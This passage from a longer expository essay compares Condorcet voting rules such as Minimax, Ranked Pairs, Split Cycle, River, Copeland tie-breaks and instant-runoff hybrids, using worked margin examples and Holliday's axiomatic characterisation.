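In the second set, every match has the same winner as before, but the margins are distributed differently among the matches. The five rules now give three different results.

Minimax elects B. The largest losses are 4 for A, 2 for B, 12 for C and 10 for D.

Ranked Pairs elects A. It keeps A over C (12), C over D (10), B over D (8) and B over C (6). The next result is D over A (4), but A is already above D through C, so the rule drops it. The last result, A over B (2), doesn't conflict with those already kept, so the rule keeps it too. The final order is A, B, C, D.

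Kemeny's rule also elects A. The order ABCD overrules only D's win over A, for a penalty of 4. The best order with B first is BACD, which overrules D's win over A and A's win over B, for a penalty of 6.

The beat-path rule elects B. Only A beats B, by 2, so every path to B ends with that win and has a strength of at most 2. B has a path of strength 4 to A, since B beats D by 8 and D beats A by 4. B also has paths of strength 6 to C and 8 to D.

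Split Cycle leaves A and B tied because it discards the only loss each of them had. B's loss to A is the smallest in the cycle through A, B and D, and also in the cycle through all four candidates. A's loss to D is the smallest in the cycle through A, C and D.

The rules disagree because they treat D's win over A differently. That win conflicts with two much larger ones, A's win over C by 12 and C's win over D by 10, so Ranked Pairs drops it and never uses it again. When Ranked Pairs reaches A's win over B, none of the wins it has kept conflict with that result. Kemeny's rule also has to overrule D's win over A, because keeping it would mean overruling a win by at least 10. Overruling A's win over B as well would add 2 to the total of the overruled margins without allowing the rule to keep any other win.

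Under the beat-path rule, D's win over A can still be a link in a path. A has a strong path to D through C, but B can use D's win to defeat A. Split Cycle uses every cycle in the original results, so it discards D's win over A as an objection to A but still counts that win when deciding whether A's win over B stands. Minimax does not use cycles. It elects B because a loss by 2 is smaller than a loss by 4.

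Both candidates have a reasonable claim. More voters prefer A to B, and A's only loss conflicts with stronger evidence. But B's only loss is the smallest of the six losses, and B would need three more first-place ballots to become the Condorcet winner, while A would need five.

Withdrawing a candidate doesn't settle the matter either. Without B, the other three form a cycle in which A has the smallest loss, so all five rules would elect A. Without C, all five would elect B for the same reason. Holliday and Pacuit propose that a candidate who would win without some rival, and who beats that rival, should still win when the rival enters. They call this principle stability for winners. Since A beats B and B beats C, the principle requires both A and B to win, and Split Cycle satisfies it by declaring a tie.

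Each rule with a single winner has to disappoint one of them. Under Ranked Pairs and Kemeny's rule, B loses because C enters, even though B beats C and C does not win. This is the kind of spoiler effect people often complain about. Under Minimax and the beat-path rule, A loses because B enters, even though A beats B. That seems less objectionable, since B wins instead of handing victory to somebody else. But this is only one set of margins, and the beat-path rule can produce spoilers too, though Holliday and Pacuit report that this takes five candidates.

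Split Cycle's even-handedness can leave candidates tied. A tie between A and B needs a further step, such as a lottery or a runoff in which other voters may take part. Harrison-Trainor shows that with four or more candidates and random rankings, the probability of more than one Split Cycle winner does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows. Holliday and Pacuit reply that rules with fewer ties often avoid them by violating the stability principle. In their simulations with six or seven candidates and random rankings, Ranked Pairs violated the principle in about 85 per cent of the elections where it had fewer winners than Split Cycle. Split Cycle was designed to satisfy that principle, so the figure will not persuade someone who thinks that an election should produce one winner.

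### Stable Voting and River

Two newer rules also choose from the Split Cycle winners, but normally leave only one. **Stable Voting**, also proposed by Holliday and Pacuit, goes through the matches won by Split Cycle winners, from the largest margin to the smallest. It elects the first match winner who would also win the election under Stable Voting if the loser of that match were not running.

In the second set, the list begins with A's win over C by 12. Without C, B would win, so A does not pass. The next entry is B's win over D by 8. Without D, A is the Condorcet winner, so B does not pass. The third entry is B's win over C by 6. Without C, B would win, so Stable Voting elects B.

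**River** is a simpler relative of Ranked Pairs. Heitzig first described it on a mailing list in 2004, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) analyze it fully in *The River Method*. River goes through the results in the same order as Ranked Pairs and also drops any result that would complete a cycle. Unlike Ranked Pairs, it also skips a result if the losing candidate already has a loss among the results kept. Every candidate except the winner therefore ends up with exactly one kept loss, so an election with four candidates keeps only three results.

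In the first set, River keeps A over B, B over C and D over A, and can stop there with D as the winner. In the second set, it keeps A over C and C over D. It then skips B over D and B over C, because it has already kept a loss for both C and D. It also skips D over A, which would complete a cycle, and keeps A over B, so A wins.

| Rule | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | D | B |
| Beat path | D | B |
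| Stable Voting | D | B |
| Ranked Pairs | D | A |
| Kemeny | D | A |
| River | D | A |
| Split Cycle | D | A and B |

River's main advantage is that a candidate Z never affects the result if every voter ranks some other candidate Y above Z. Döring and colleagues show that River has this property, but Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs, the beat-path rule and Stable Voting do not. Under the other four rules, a party might gain by nominating an extra candidate whom everybody considers worse than one already running. Another weakness of Stable Voting is that moving a winner up on some ballots can make that candidate lose.

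River is also easier to compute than Ranked Pairs when some margins are equal. Under either rule, the winner may then depend on which of the equal results is considered first. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives an efficient way to find every candidate who could win under River for some order of the equal results. For Ranked Pairs the same problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. With four or five candidates, a computer can try the possible orders, so the difference matters mainly in elections with many more candidates.

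### When Minimax elects the Condorcet loser

In an example from Harrison-Trainor, three candidates form a cycle with margins of 7, 9 and 11, and each beats a fourth candidate, D, by at most 5. For instance, A could beat B by 7, B could beat C by 9 and C could beat A by 11, while D loses to A, B and C by 5, 3 and 1. The largest losses are then 11 for A, 7 for B, 9 for C and 5 for D. Minimax elects D because D's largest loss is the smallest, even though D loses every match.

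The other four main rules elect B. None of D's losses belongs to a cycle, because D has no wins. Split Cycle therefore keeps them all and discards only A's win over B. Ranked Pairs keeps all of D's losses for the same reason. Under the beat-path rule, D has no path to any other candidate. Kemeny's rule can put B first by overruling a margin of 7, while putting D first would require overruling margins that total at least 16, because it would have to reverse D's three losses and break the cycle.

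Such a result is hard to explain to voters, because each of the other candidates would beat D head-to-head. The example also shows how similar candidates can lose under Minimax because several of them run. Suppose every voter ranks A, B and C together, in any order, either all above D or all below. Each of the three then beats D by the same margin, say 5. D would lose if only one of them ran, but wins if all three run and form a cycle with margins of 7, 9 and 11. Ranked Pairs, the beat-path rule and Split Cycle avoid this problem because they satisfy Tideman's independence of clones condition, under which adding a candidate very similar to one already running cannot change the result in this way.

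The defence of Minimax is that having only small losses may matter more than having many wins. If D takes office, the largest majority that prefers a single replacement has a margin of 5, compared with 7 if B takes office. Six more ballots with D in first place would make D the Condorcet winner, while B would need eight. If these margins are tiny compared with the electorate, D's three losses may reflect little more than who happened to vote that day.

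This defence works better for the first set of margins than for the Condorcet loser. In the first set, D lost narrowly to B and C but had a chain of larger wins leading back to each of them, which was evidence in D's favour. The Condorcet loser has no wins. If all six margins are tiny, there is reason to doubt the whole cycle, including B's loss to A, but no particular reason to choose D.

A better argument for Minimax is how it treats new voters. Holliday and Pacuit compare six rules for elections with more than three candidates, and only Minimax satisfies positive involvement, their condition about spoilers, and the condition that a winner who moves from last to first on a ballot becomes the sole winner. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that, with four or more candidates and at least 12 voters, every rule that elects Condorcet winners and always names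 a single winner sometimes gives voters a reason not to vote. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, a computer search found a rule that avoids this problem.

That rule chose a Minimax winner in 99.8 per cent of the possible sets of margins and a Kemeny winner in 98 per cent. These figures overstate the agreement, because 80 per cent of the sets had a Condorcet winner, whom all three rules must elect. In the remaining 20 per cent, the rule agreed with Minimax in about 99 per cent of cases and with Kemeny's rule in about 90 per cent. It also never chose anyone outside the Smith set. In very small electorates, then, a rule can nearly always choose a Minimax winner without ever electing a Condorcet loser.

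### What it costs to avoid this

An obvious fix is to apply Minimax only to the members of the Smith set. In the example above, this removes D and elects B. But Holliday and Pacuit point out that the modified rule no longer satisfies positive involvement, even with four candidates.

No cleverer repair will avoid every cost. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no voting rule can meet all four of these conditions:

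1. It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
2. It never elects a Condorcet loser.
3. It satisfies positive involvement.
4. If several candidates tie, adding a single suitable ballot can make any one of them the sole winner.

Any three of the conditions are compatible, as four familiar rules show. The Borda count fails only the first, Minimax only the second, Ranked Pairs only the third and Split Cycle only the fourth. The theorem still holds if the fourth condition allows ten, or even a thousand, extra ballots to break a tie.

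Ranked Pairs can fail the third condition with just four candidates and two new voters. Suppose the middle column gives the margins before two more people vote ADBC.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 16 | 18 |
| A beats C | 14 | 16 |
| D beats B | 12 | 14 |
| C beats D | 10 | 8 |
| B beats C | 8 | 10 |
| D beats A | 6 | 4 |

Before they arrive, Ranked Pairs keeps the first four results. It drops B's win over C, because C is already above B by way of D, and it drops D's win over A, because A is already above D by way of C. A wins. After they arrive, B's win over C is larger than C's win over D, so the rule considers it first and keeps it. The rule then drops C's win over D, because D is already above C by way of B. A was above D only because of C's win over D, so the rule now keeps D's win over A, and D wins.

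Two voters who ranked A first therefore made A lose, even though they reduced A's only loss from 6 to 4. Minimax elects A before and after this change. Split Cycle elects A before it and leaves A and D tied for the win afterwards.

Holliday's proof of the general theorem uses five candidates. In an earlier paper, he proved the same incompatibility for four candidates, but only for rules that depend on the order of the margins, not their exact sizes. These rules include Minimax, Ranked Pairs, the beat-path rule and Split Cycle. Holliday notes that it is an open question whether a rule for four candidates could meet all four conditions by using more information.

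## How do rules that count wins first choose?

In the first set of margins above, every rule that compared the sizes of losses elected D, who had won one match and lost two. A and B had each won two and lost one. Many sports leagues would place A and B above D, because they count wins first and use scores only to separate teams with equal records. Some voting rules work the same way.

### Copeland's rule and its ties

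Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. A. H. Copeland described it in seminar notes at the University of Michigan in 1951, but it is nearly the same as Llull's medieval method. The two differ only in tied matches, where the usual version of Copeland's rule gives each candidate half a point and Llull's gives each a full point.

Copeland's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. With four candidates and no Condorcet winner, it always ends in a tie among the candidates with one loss, so the tie-break chooses the winner.

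In a four-way cycle, though, the shortlist excludes the two candidates with two losses each, however small those losses are, so D can't win in the first set. With five candidates, three of the eight types without a Condorcet winner have one candidate with more wins than any other. The rule elects that candidate without a tie-break, whatever the margins.

### Three ways to break the tie

One tie-break adds up each leader's margins against all the other candidates, counting losses as negative, and elects the leader with the highest total. Another elects the leader with the smallest loss. A third elects the winner of the match between the leaders. In both sets of margins from the previous section, the leaders are A and B.

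| | A, first set | B, first set | A, second set | B, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Size of only loss | 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Match between A and B | Wins by 12 | Loses by 12 | Wins by 2 | Loses by 2 |

All three tie-breaks elect A in the first set. In the second set, total margin and smallest loss elect B, while the match between the leaders elects A.

In *The Fairest Vote of All*, an article for a general audience, Dasgupta and Maskin (2004) proposed a version of the total-margin tie-break. If no candidate beats every opponent, their rule takes the candidates who beat the most opponents and elects the one with the highest rank-order score, or Borda count. Each ballot gives a candidate one point, plus one for every candidate ranked lower, so with four candidates the first choice gets four points and the last gets one. If every voter ranks every candidate,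 the points therefore put the candidates in the same order as their total margins.

Foley (2021), in *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries*, uses the same tie-break under the name of total vote differential. Foley compares it to goal difference in football: a 4–1 win shows more strength than a 3–2 win, and the same is true of a 60–40 majority and a 55–45 one. Foley's round-robin voting is meant mainly for primaries, where it would choose two finalists for the general election. In a four-way cycle, the two leaders are the finalists, so the tie-break has no effect on who advances. If no voter changed their mind before the final in the second set, A would beat B by 2, even though B has the higher total margin. (Foley's later proposal, Foley (2026), in *Bracket Voting*, gives four candidates semifinals and a final.)

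A reform advocate known as Sass devised Ranked Robin, a version of Copeland's rule, in 2021 to make the results easy for voters to read. According to *Ranked Robin*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, the first tie-break adds up each leader's margins over the *other leaders* only. With two leaders, that is the match between them, so A wins in the second set. Margins over all the candidates count only if this step also ends in a tie. Electowiki describes the rule as mathematically identical to Dasgupta and Maskin's, including the first tie-break. But if the rank-order score covers all the candidates, as Holliday reads their proposal, the two rules elect different people here.

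The Equal Vote Coalition, an American group that promotes Ranked Robin, has not settled on a tie-break. An earlier version of its page *Ranked Robin* referred readers to Electowiki for the details. The newer version offers three options: the most matches won, the most first choices, or the smallest worst loss. The first option can never settle a four-candidate election that has no Condorcet winner. The page also calls the lack of agreement on tie-breaks the main barrier to adopting such rules in the United States.

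Foley and Maskin (2025) write that the choice of completion rule "isn't particularly crucial", except perhaps for discouraging strategic voting, because a Condorcet winner nearly always exists. But they say it is an open question how much the rule matters for public acceptance. A law has to include some completion rule, and opponents can attack that rule even if it rarely applies.

### How a weak candidate can decide the total

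The trouble with total margins is that they reward leaders for beating weak candidates heavily. Foley's own five-candidate example shows this. A Conservative wins every match, and three others tie for second place with two wins each. Their matches end as follows:

| Candidate | Against Conservative | Against Liberal | Against Opportunist | Against Populist | Against Progressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
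| Liberal | −20 | – | −12 | +2 | +50 | 20 |
| Opportunist | −20 | +12 | – | −4 | +20 | 8 |
| Populist | −20 | −2 | +4 | – | +20 | 2 |

The Liberal has the highest total and becomes the second finalist. But the Opportunist beats the Liberal by 12 points, and the Liberal is ahead only because of a 50-point win over the Progressive, who loses to everybody. Without the Progressive, the three other candidates would still be tied on wins, but their totals would be −30 for the Liberal, −12 for the Opportunist and −18 for the Populist, so the Opportunist would be the second finalist.

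Foley would treat the 50-point win as informative because it shows how the electorate as a whole regards the Liberal. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure general popularity, but less convincing as a way to choose between the Liberal and the Opportunist, because the extra votes reflect voters' opinions of a third candidate.

Total margin can also fail to elect the leader with the smallest loss, as Black's rule did with three candidates. In an example from Foley and Maskin, A beats B by 32 points, B beats C by 38 and C beats A by 30. A has the smallest loss, but B wins with a total of 6 to A's 2. B would still win if a fourth candidate came last on every ballot. If the fourth candidate instead lost to A by 40 points and to B and C by 10, A would have the highest total.

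Equal Vote's *Condorcet Voting* also objects that using the Borda count as a completion rule encourages strategic voting. A voter can reduce a strong rival's total by ranking that rival below candidates who have no chance of winning. Using the Borda count only to break ties among the leaders makes this tactic less useful but does not remove the incentive.

### Most wins, then smallest loss

Holliday first proposed the smallest-loss tie-break in the journal *Representation* in 2025, for general elections with four finalists like those in Alaska. The rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If several candidates tie for the most, it elects the one among them with the smallest loss. Simplicity was a large part of the motivation. Holliday quotes the writer William Poundstone, who joked that talk of cycles and beat-paths makes people without doctorates "run screaming for the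 exits".

The first paper also considered a variant that elects the leader who beats all the other leaders or, if there is none, the leader with the smallest loss to another leader. With four candidates, the two versions disagree only in a four-way cycle where the leader who lost the leaders' match has the smaller loss, as B does in the second set. Holliday calls this extremely rare. A probably has the smaller loss in most four-way cycles, because the results follow the order ABCD except for D's win over A, and if the voters roughly agree on that order, D's win is likely to be narrow.

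In the rare cases where they disagree, the variant is attractive because a majority prefers its winner to the other leader. Holliday's second paper argues that the smallest loss is still the better tie-break. Its premise is that, without a Condorcet winner, a rule should elect the candidate who is closest to being one.

But "closest" has several reasonable meanings, and none is obviously the right one. H. P. Young observed in 1977 that if it means needing the fewest additional voters, the closest candidate is the Minimax winner. Christian Klamler showed in 2005 that if it means needing the fewest matches reversed, the closest is the Copeland winner. In the first set, D is closest by Young's measure, and A and B tie by Klamler's. Young also considered how many voters would have to be *removed*, which can't be worked out from the margins because it depends on the ballots themselves.

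Holliday therefore doesn't choose between Young's and Klamler's measures, but argues from a condition that both support and leaves the remaining cases to other principles.

### Five conditions on a voting rule

Voting theorists call such principles axioms. Holliday uses five.

1. **Proximity to Condorcet.** Suppose A would become the Condorcet winner if one of A's margins improved by some amount, while B would not become the Condorcet winner even if *all* of B's margins improved by that amount. Then B should not be the sole winner.
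2. **Independence of Irrelevant Defeats.** If A wins, changing the result or margin of a match between two other candidates should not make B the winner, unless B is one of those two.
3. **Win Monotonicity.** If A wins, and one of A's wins grows by the same amount as one of B's wins over somebody other than A, then A should still win.
4. **Win Dominance.** B should not win if A beats B and also beats everyone whom B beats, by at least as large a margin as B does.
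5. **Rare Ties.** If no two matches have the same margin, there should be only one winner.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the first condition has a simpler form: if A has only one loss, and B has any loss larger than that, B can't be the sole winner. The condition doesn't apply if A has one loss, by 6, and B has two, by 4 and 2. Improving one of A's margins by 7 would make A the Condorcet winner, but improving all of B's by 7 would do the same for B. Copeland's rule and Minimax disagree in cases like this, and the first condition doesn't favor either.

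The second condition adapts an idea that Ariel Rubinstein used in 1980 to justify Copeland's method of ranking candidates. It is weaker than Kenneth Arrow's independence condition, under which only the voters' rankings of A against B may affect how society ranks those two. Under Rubinstein's version, how A and B each perform against C may also affect their ranking, but how C performs against D may not.

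All five conditions rest on the assumption that the rule is margin-based. Holliday supports this assumption with another theorem, proved with Yifeng Ding and Eric Pacuit, that derives it from three principles about ballots. One is that two exactly opposite ballots should cancel out. Someone who thinks first choices deserve extra weight would object to this assumption before even considering the five conditions.

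The table shows how the rules fare with four candidates.

| Condition | Copeland, no tie-break | Minimax | Total margin | Leaders' match | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity to Condorcet | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Independence of Irrelevant Defeats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Win Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Win Dominance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
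| Rare Ties | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Total margin technically fails Rare Ties, because two leaders with different margins can have the same total. For example, margins of 13, 3 and −1 add up to 15, and so do margins of 11, 7 and −3. Such ties would hardly ever happen in a large election. Total margin's failure of Proximity to Condorcet is more serious, because the rule can pass over the leader with the smallest loss, as in Foley and Maskin's example.

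The second set shows both failures of the leaders' match. B's only loss is by 2 and A's is by 4, so Proximity to Condorcet rules out A as the sole winner, but the leaders' match elects A. If D had beaten C instead of losing, A, B and D would have two wins each and form a cycle, so no leader would beat the other two. The variant would then elect B, who has the smallest loss. The winner would change from A to B even though no margin involving either of them had changed.

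### Why only one rule remains

Holliday proves that, with up to four candidates and no equal margins, any rule that meets all five conditions elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If candidates tie for the most wins, such a rule elects the tied candidate with the smallest loss.

Most of the proof is short. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate needs no improvement, so Proximity to Condorcet allows nobody else to win. If three candidates form a cycle and all beat the fourth, Win Dominance excludes the fourth, who has no wins. The other three have one loss each, and Proximity to Condorcet excludes the two with the larger losses.

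In a four-way cycle, Proximity to Condorcet excludes the leader with the larger loss. Excluding C and D is harder because, although they have two losses each, their losses may be smaller than the leaders'. The first set is a good test because D wins there under all the main rules of the previous section. Suppose a rule meets all five conditions and elects D. Holliday's argument then changes the margins in two steps.

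| Match | First set | After step one | After step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A by 12 | A by 12 | A by 12 |
| A against C | A by 6 | A by 6 | C by 30 |
| B against C | B by 10 | B by 20 | B by 20 |
| B against D | B by 4 | B by 4 | B by 4 |
| C against D | C by 2 | C by 2 | C by 2 |
| D against A | D by 8 | D by 18 | D by 18 |

Step one adds 10 to D's win over A and 10 to B's win over C. By Win Monotonicity, D must still win.

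Step two reverses the match between A and C, so that C wins by 30. D beats only A, and C now beats A by more and also beats D, so Win Dominance excludes D. B's only loss is by 12, while A has lost by 30 and C by 20, so Proximity to Condorcet excludes A and C. Rare Ties requires a single winner, which must be B. But step two changed only the match between A and C, and by Independence of Irrelevant Defeats that can't move the win from D to B, so the rule can't have elected D in the first place.

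A similar argument excludes C. If A has a smaller loss than B, we raise B's win over D until it is the largest margin. B then dominates C in wins, and A is the only candidate who can win. But the match between B and D is irrelevant to the choice between C and A, so C can't have won before the change. If B has the smaller loss and C wins, we add a large amount to both C's win over D and A's win over B. C still wins by Win Monotonicity, but A now has the smaller loss, and we have just shown that C can't win in that case.

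The steps also show where other rules differ from Holliday's. Minimax elects D at every stage and breaks Win Dominance at the last one. Ranked Pairs elects D after step one and B after step two, so it breaks Independence of Irrelevant Defeats.

None of the five conditions is redundant. For each one, Holliday gives a rule that fails it and meets the other four. For example, Copeland's rule without a tie-break fails only Rare Ties, and Minimax fails only Win Dominance.

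### Is Win Dominance reasonable?

Holliday calls Win Dominance plausibly the least compelling of the five, because it can exclude a candidate whose losses are all small. After step two, D has lost by 4 and by 2, while C has lost to B by 20. The condition still rules D out because C has a better set of wins, however small D's losses are, though it doesn't require C to win. Someone who thinks the main objection to a winner is the size of the majority who would prefer somebody else has no reason to accept this.

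Win Dominance looks most plausible when applied to a Condorcet loser, who has no wins and whom everyone else therefore dominates. But Holliday's theorem needs more than the weaker requirement that a rule never elects a Condorcet loser. With four candidates, Minimax restricted to the Smith set meets that requirement and the theorem's other four conditions. When there is no Condorcet winner, it elects the candidate with the smallest worst loss among those who have at least one win. A match between C and D doesn't affect A's or B's wins and losses, so it can't change which of those two comes out ahead. In the first set, this rule elects D.

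The weaker requirement therefore leaves open whether A or D should win the first set. Win Dominance settles the question in A's favour by giving wins a priority that supporters of Minimax would dispute. The theorem shows what someone has to accept to reach Holliday's rule, but it will not persuade many people who already favour Minimax. Holliday presents it roughly this way, as a set of principles that leads to one rule rather than a refutation of Minimax.

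Independence of Irrelevant Defeats deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it prevents a rule from using chains of wins. Part of the case for D in the first set was the chain of large wins that led from D through A and B to C. Anyone persuaded by that chain thinks the match between B and C is relevant to D's claim. This is probably the condition that supporters of Ranked Pairs or the beat-path rule should reject.

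### What the rule gives up

Holliday's rule also fails positive involvement, because adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose. In the first set it elects A, but if three more voters cast the ballot ADBC, it elects D. C had beaten D by 2, so D now beats C by 1 and ties A and B with two wins each. D's only remaining loss, to B, shrinks from 4 to 1, while A's loss to D shrinks only from 8 to 5. D wins because its loss is the smallest of the three.

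This happens because the rule counts wins first. A difference of three votes in the close match between C and D moved D from outside the shortlist to the top of it. Minimax elects D with or without the three voters. With the total-margin tie-break, A would have won both times.

Counting wins also makes the result depend on how many similar candidates are running. In Condorcet's second election, B wins because B's loss to A, by 6, is the smallest. Suppose A's party nominates a second candidate, A2, whom all 60 voters rank immediately below A. A and C each beat A2, but B loses to A2 by 6, the same margin as B's loss to A. A and C now have the most wins, and A is elected because A lost to C by only 10, while C lost to B by 24.

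Electowiki calls this teaming and acknowledges that Ranked Robin is open to it when there is no Condorcet winner. Who benefits depends on the tie-break. Total margin would also elect A, but Ranked Robin's first tie-break would elect C, who beats A, so the party would still lose, but to a different opponent. Ranked Pairs, the beat-path rule and Split Cycle are immune to clones, so B would still win under all three. Deliberate teaming would be difficult because a party would need to foresee a cycle, but teaming could also happen by accident.

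### Five candidates with two losses each

When five candidates have two losses each, Holliday's rule has to specify which loss counts. In every other five-candidate pattern without a Condorcet winner, the candidates with the most wins have only one loss each.

Suppose A loses by 6 and by 2, B loses by 4 and by 4, and everyone else's losses are larger. Holliday's first paper suggested comparing the worst losses, which elects B. The second paper compares the smallest losses, which elects A. The argument for A is that reversing A's loss by 2 would give A three wins, more than anyone else. Improving that margin by 3 is enough, while the same improvement in any other candidate's loss would leave that candidate's record unchanged. Holliday also thinks voters will find "the smallest loss" easier to grasp than "the candidate whose worst loss is smallest".

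The newer version is simpler, but it ignores A's other loss. If A had lost by 600 and by 2, the rule would still elect A over B. It would be hard to explain to the voters in that majority of 600 why A's good result in another match made theirs irrelevant. B, by contrast, would need only five more first-place ballots to become the Condorcet winner. The case for A assumes that candidates should be judged by how close they are to having the most wins, rather than to winning every match.

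Holliday turns that goal into a condition called Proximity to Copeland, which replaces "the Condorcet winner" in Proximity to Condorcet with "the only candidate with the most wins". An improvement of zero is allowed, so the condition requires a rule to elect a sole leader whenever there is one. Holliday admits that this assumes the point in dispute and will not persuade sceptics, though many voters may find it natural because they know the idea from sport. The sceptics have a case, because a sole leader can have a serious loss. With the ballots ABCDE, DBEAC and CEADB, A was the sole leader but lost to E, who lost to everyone else. The condition would require A's election even if that loss were the largest in all ten head-to-head matches.

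The other addition is Immunity to Spoilers, the condition from the previous section. It says that if a candidate would win without a newcomer and beats the newcomer head-to-head, the newcomer's entry should not make a third candidate win. Comparing smallest losses and comparing worst losses both satisfy it, but the leaders' match does not. In the second set, B would win if C were not running, and B beats C, but with C in the race the leaders' match elects A. The condition does not apply to the clone A2 in the earlier example, because B loses to A2.

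Immunity to Spoilers, together with Rare Ties and majority rule for two candidates, forces a rule to elect the Condorcet winner, however many candidates there are. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner among A, B and C, but the rule elects C. If B had not run, A would have beaten C and won. A also beats B, so B's entry can't make C the winner without violating Immunity to Spoilers, which is a contradiction. The same argument extends the result from three candidates to four, from four to five, and so on.

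Holliday replaces Proximity to Condorcet with Proximity to Copeland, adds Immunity to Spoilers, and proves that the smallest-loss version is then the only rule left for up to five candidates. Proximity to Copeland settles the cases with a sole leader and the case where everyone has two losses. The other four types have two or three leaders with one loss each. In each type, Holliday removes a candidate, Y, who has at most one win and loses to every leader.

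Without Y, the election has four candidates and no Condorcet winner, so by the earlier theorem the leader with the smallest loss wins. That leader beats Y, so by Immunity to Spoilers either that leader or Y must win when all five run.

The last step is to exclude Y. In two of the types, Y has no wins, so Win Dominance excludes it. In the other two, Y beats just one candidate. Holliday increases the margin of another candidate's win over that opponent until it is the largest of all, so that Win Dominance excludes Y. The changed match involves neither Y nor the leader with the smallest loss, so by Independence of Irrelevant Defeats, Y could not have won before the change either.

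### Six candidates and beyond

Holliday leaves open whether these or similar conditions single out the rule for six or more candidates. The choice between the smallest loss and the worst loss also comes up more often in those elections. With six candidates, the leaders all have two losses whenever the win record is 3-3-3-3-3-0, 3-3-3-3-2-1 or 3-3-3-2-2-2.

Rules that count wins can also differ more sharply from rules that compare losses. On its page about Condorcet voting, Equal Vote recommends Minimax within the Smith set, on the advice of Nicolaus Tideman and others, and illustrates it with six candidates. Dre and Edith each win four of their five matches. Dre's only loss is by 27 votes and Edith's is by 16, so Holliday's rule elects Edith. Ben wins two matches and loses three, by 3, 12 and 3 votes. Everyone else in the Smith set has a loss larger than 12, so Equal Vote's recommended rule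 elects Ben, although Edith has twice as many wins and beats him head-to-head.

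## How do rules that eliminate candidates or fix an order of matches choose?

Some rules eliminate one or more candidates at a time, reassessing those who remain after each stage. Others use head-to-head matches in a fixed order, and the loser of each match drops out. Each stage is easy to follow, and several of these rules always finish with one candidate, so they need no separate completion rule. When there is a cycle, though, the winner can depend on who drops out first.

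### Instant-runoff voting and four hybrids

Instant-runoff voting, often called ranked-choice voting in the United States, counts each ballot for its first choice. It then removes the candidate with the fewest ballots and moves each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until one candidate remains. In *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, Green-Armytage credits Robert Ware with first applying the idea to a single office, in 1871. Alaska adopted instant-runoff voting to choose among four finalists.

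Instant runoff can't elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to win the last match. But it can remove a Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's first election, C is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first choices. Instant runoff removes C and elects B, although 41 of the 60 voters prefer C to B.

The simplest fix is to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and use instant runoff otherwise. Rules of this kind are called Condorcet-IRV. Green-Armytage compares four versions and refers to instant runoff as "AV", short for its British name, the alternative vote.

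| Rule | Procedure | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodall | Run instant runoff and elect the member of the Smith set who lasts longest | B | B |
| Benham | Remove the candidate with the fewest first choices until someone beats all the others who remain | B | A |
| Smith-AV | Remove everyone outside the Smith set, then run instant runoff | A | B |
| Tideman | Alternate between removing everyone outside the Smith set and removing the candidate with the fewest first choices | A | A |

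With four candidates, Woodall's version is the same as the simple repair, because the Smith set excludes at most one candidate, the Condorcet loser, whom instant runoff would not elect anyway.

In the first example, six voters cast the ballot DABC, five cast BCAD and four cast CABD. A, B and C form a cycle, and each beats D by 9 to 6, although D has the most first choices. Instant runoff and Benham's rule both remove A first, because A has no first choices. B then beats both C and D, so Benham's rule elects B. Instant runoff removes C next and also elects B. The other two rules begin by removing D, whose six ballots go to A. C then has the fewest first choices and is removed, and A wins by beating B 10 to 5.

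The second example has four ABCD ballots, five BDAC and six CDAB, which produce the familiar four-way cycle. D has no first choices and is eliminated first. A beats both B and C head-to-head, so Benham's and Tideman's rules elect A. Woodall's rule and Smith-AV continue the instant-runoff count and eliminate A, which has the fewest first choices, with four. B then beats C and wins.

Green-Armytage expects the four rules to agree in the vast majority of elections and doesn't recommend one over the others. Smith-AV and Tideman's rule have the advantage that candidates outside the Smith set can't affect the result. In the first example, if D withdrew, the winner under the other two rules would change from B to A.

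This protection has a drawback, as another of Green-Armytage's examples shows. Eight voters cast ACBD, three BACD, seven CBDA and five DBAC. All four candidates are in the Smith set, and A wins under both Smith-AV and Tideman's rule. If two more voters list only A, A beats D by 13 to 12 instead of losing by 12 to 11, and D becomes the Condorcet loser. Both rules then remove D at the start instead of later, D's five ballots go to B, and B beats A by 15 to 10. Under Woodall's and Benham's rules, a winner never loses by gaining ballots that list only that candidate.

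### The same margins with different winners

All four hybrids use information that the margins don't contain. One example is an election with three copies each of ABCD, BCDA and DABC, the ballots that gave the four-way cycle earlier. B beats C by 9, and the other five margins are all 3. A, B and D have three first choices each, and C has none.

If two ballots that rank the candidates in opposite orders are added, they cancel out in every match, so all six margins stay the same. But two candidates each gain one first choice.

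| Ballots added | First choices for A, B, C, D | Order of removal | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACD and DCAB | 3, 4, 0, 4 | C, then A | B beats D, 7–4 |
| ABCD and DCBA | 4, 3, 0, 4 | C, then B | D beats A, 7–4 |
| ACDB and BDCA | 4, 4, 0, 3 | C, then D | A beats B, 7–4 |

Once C is eliminated, A, B and D form a cycle, so the next elimination determines the winner. When A is eliminated, for example, A's three original ballots transfer to B, who beats D. All four hybrids elect the same winner as instant runoff in each case.

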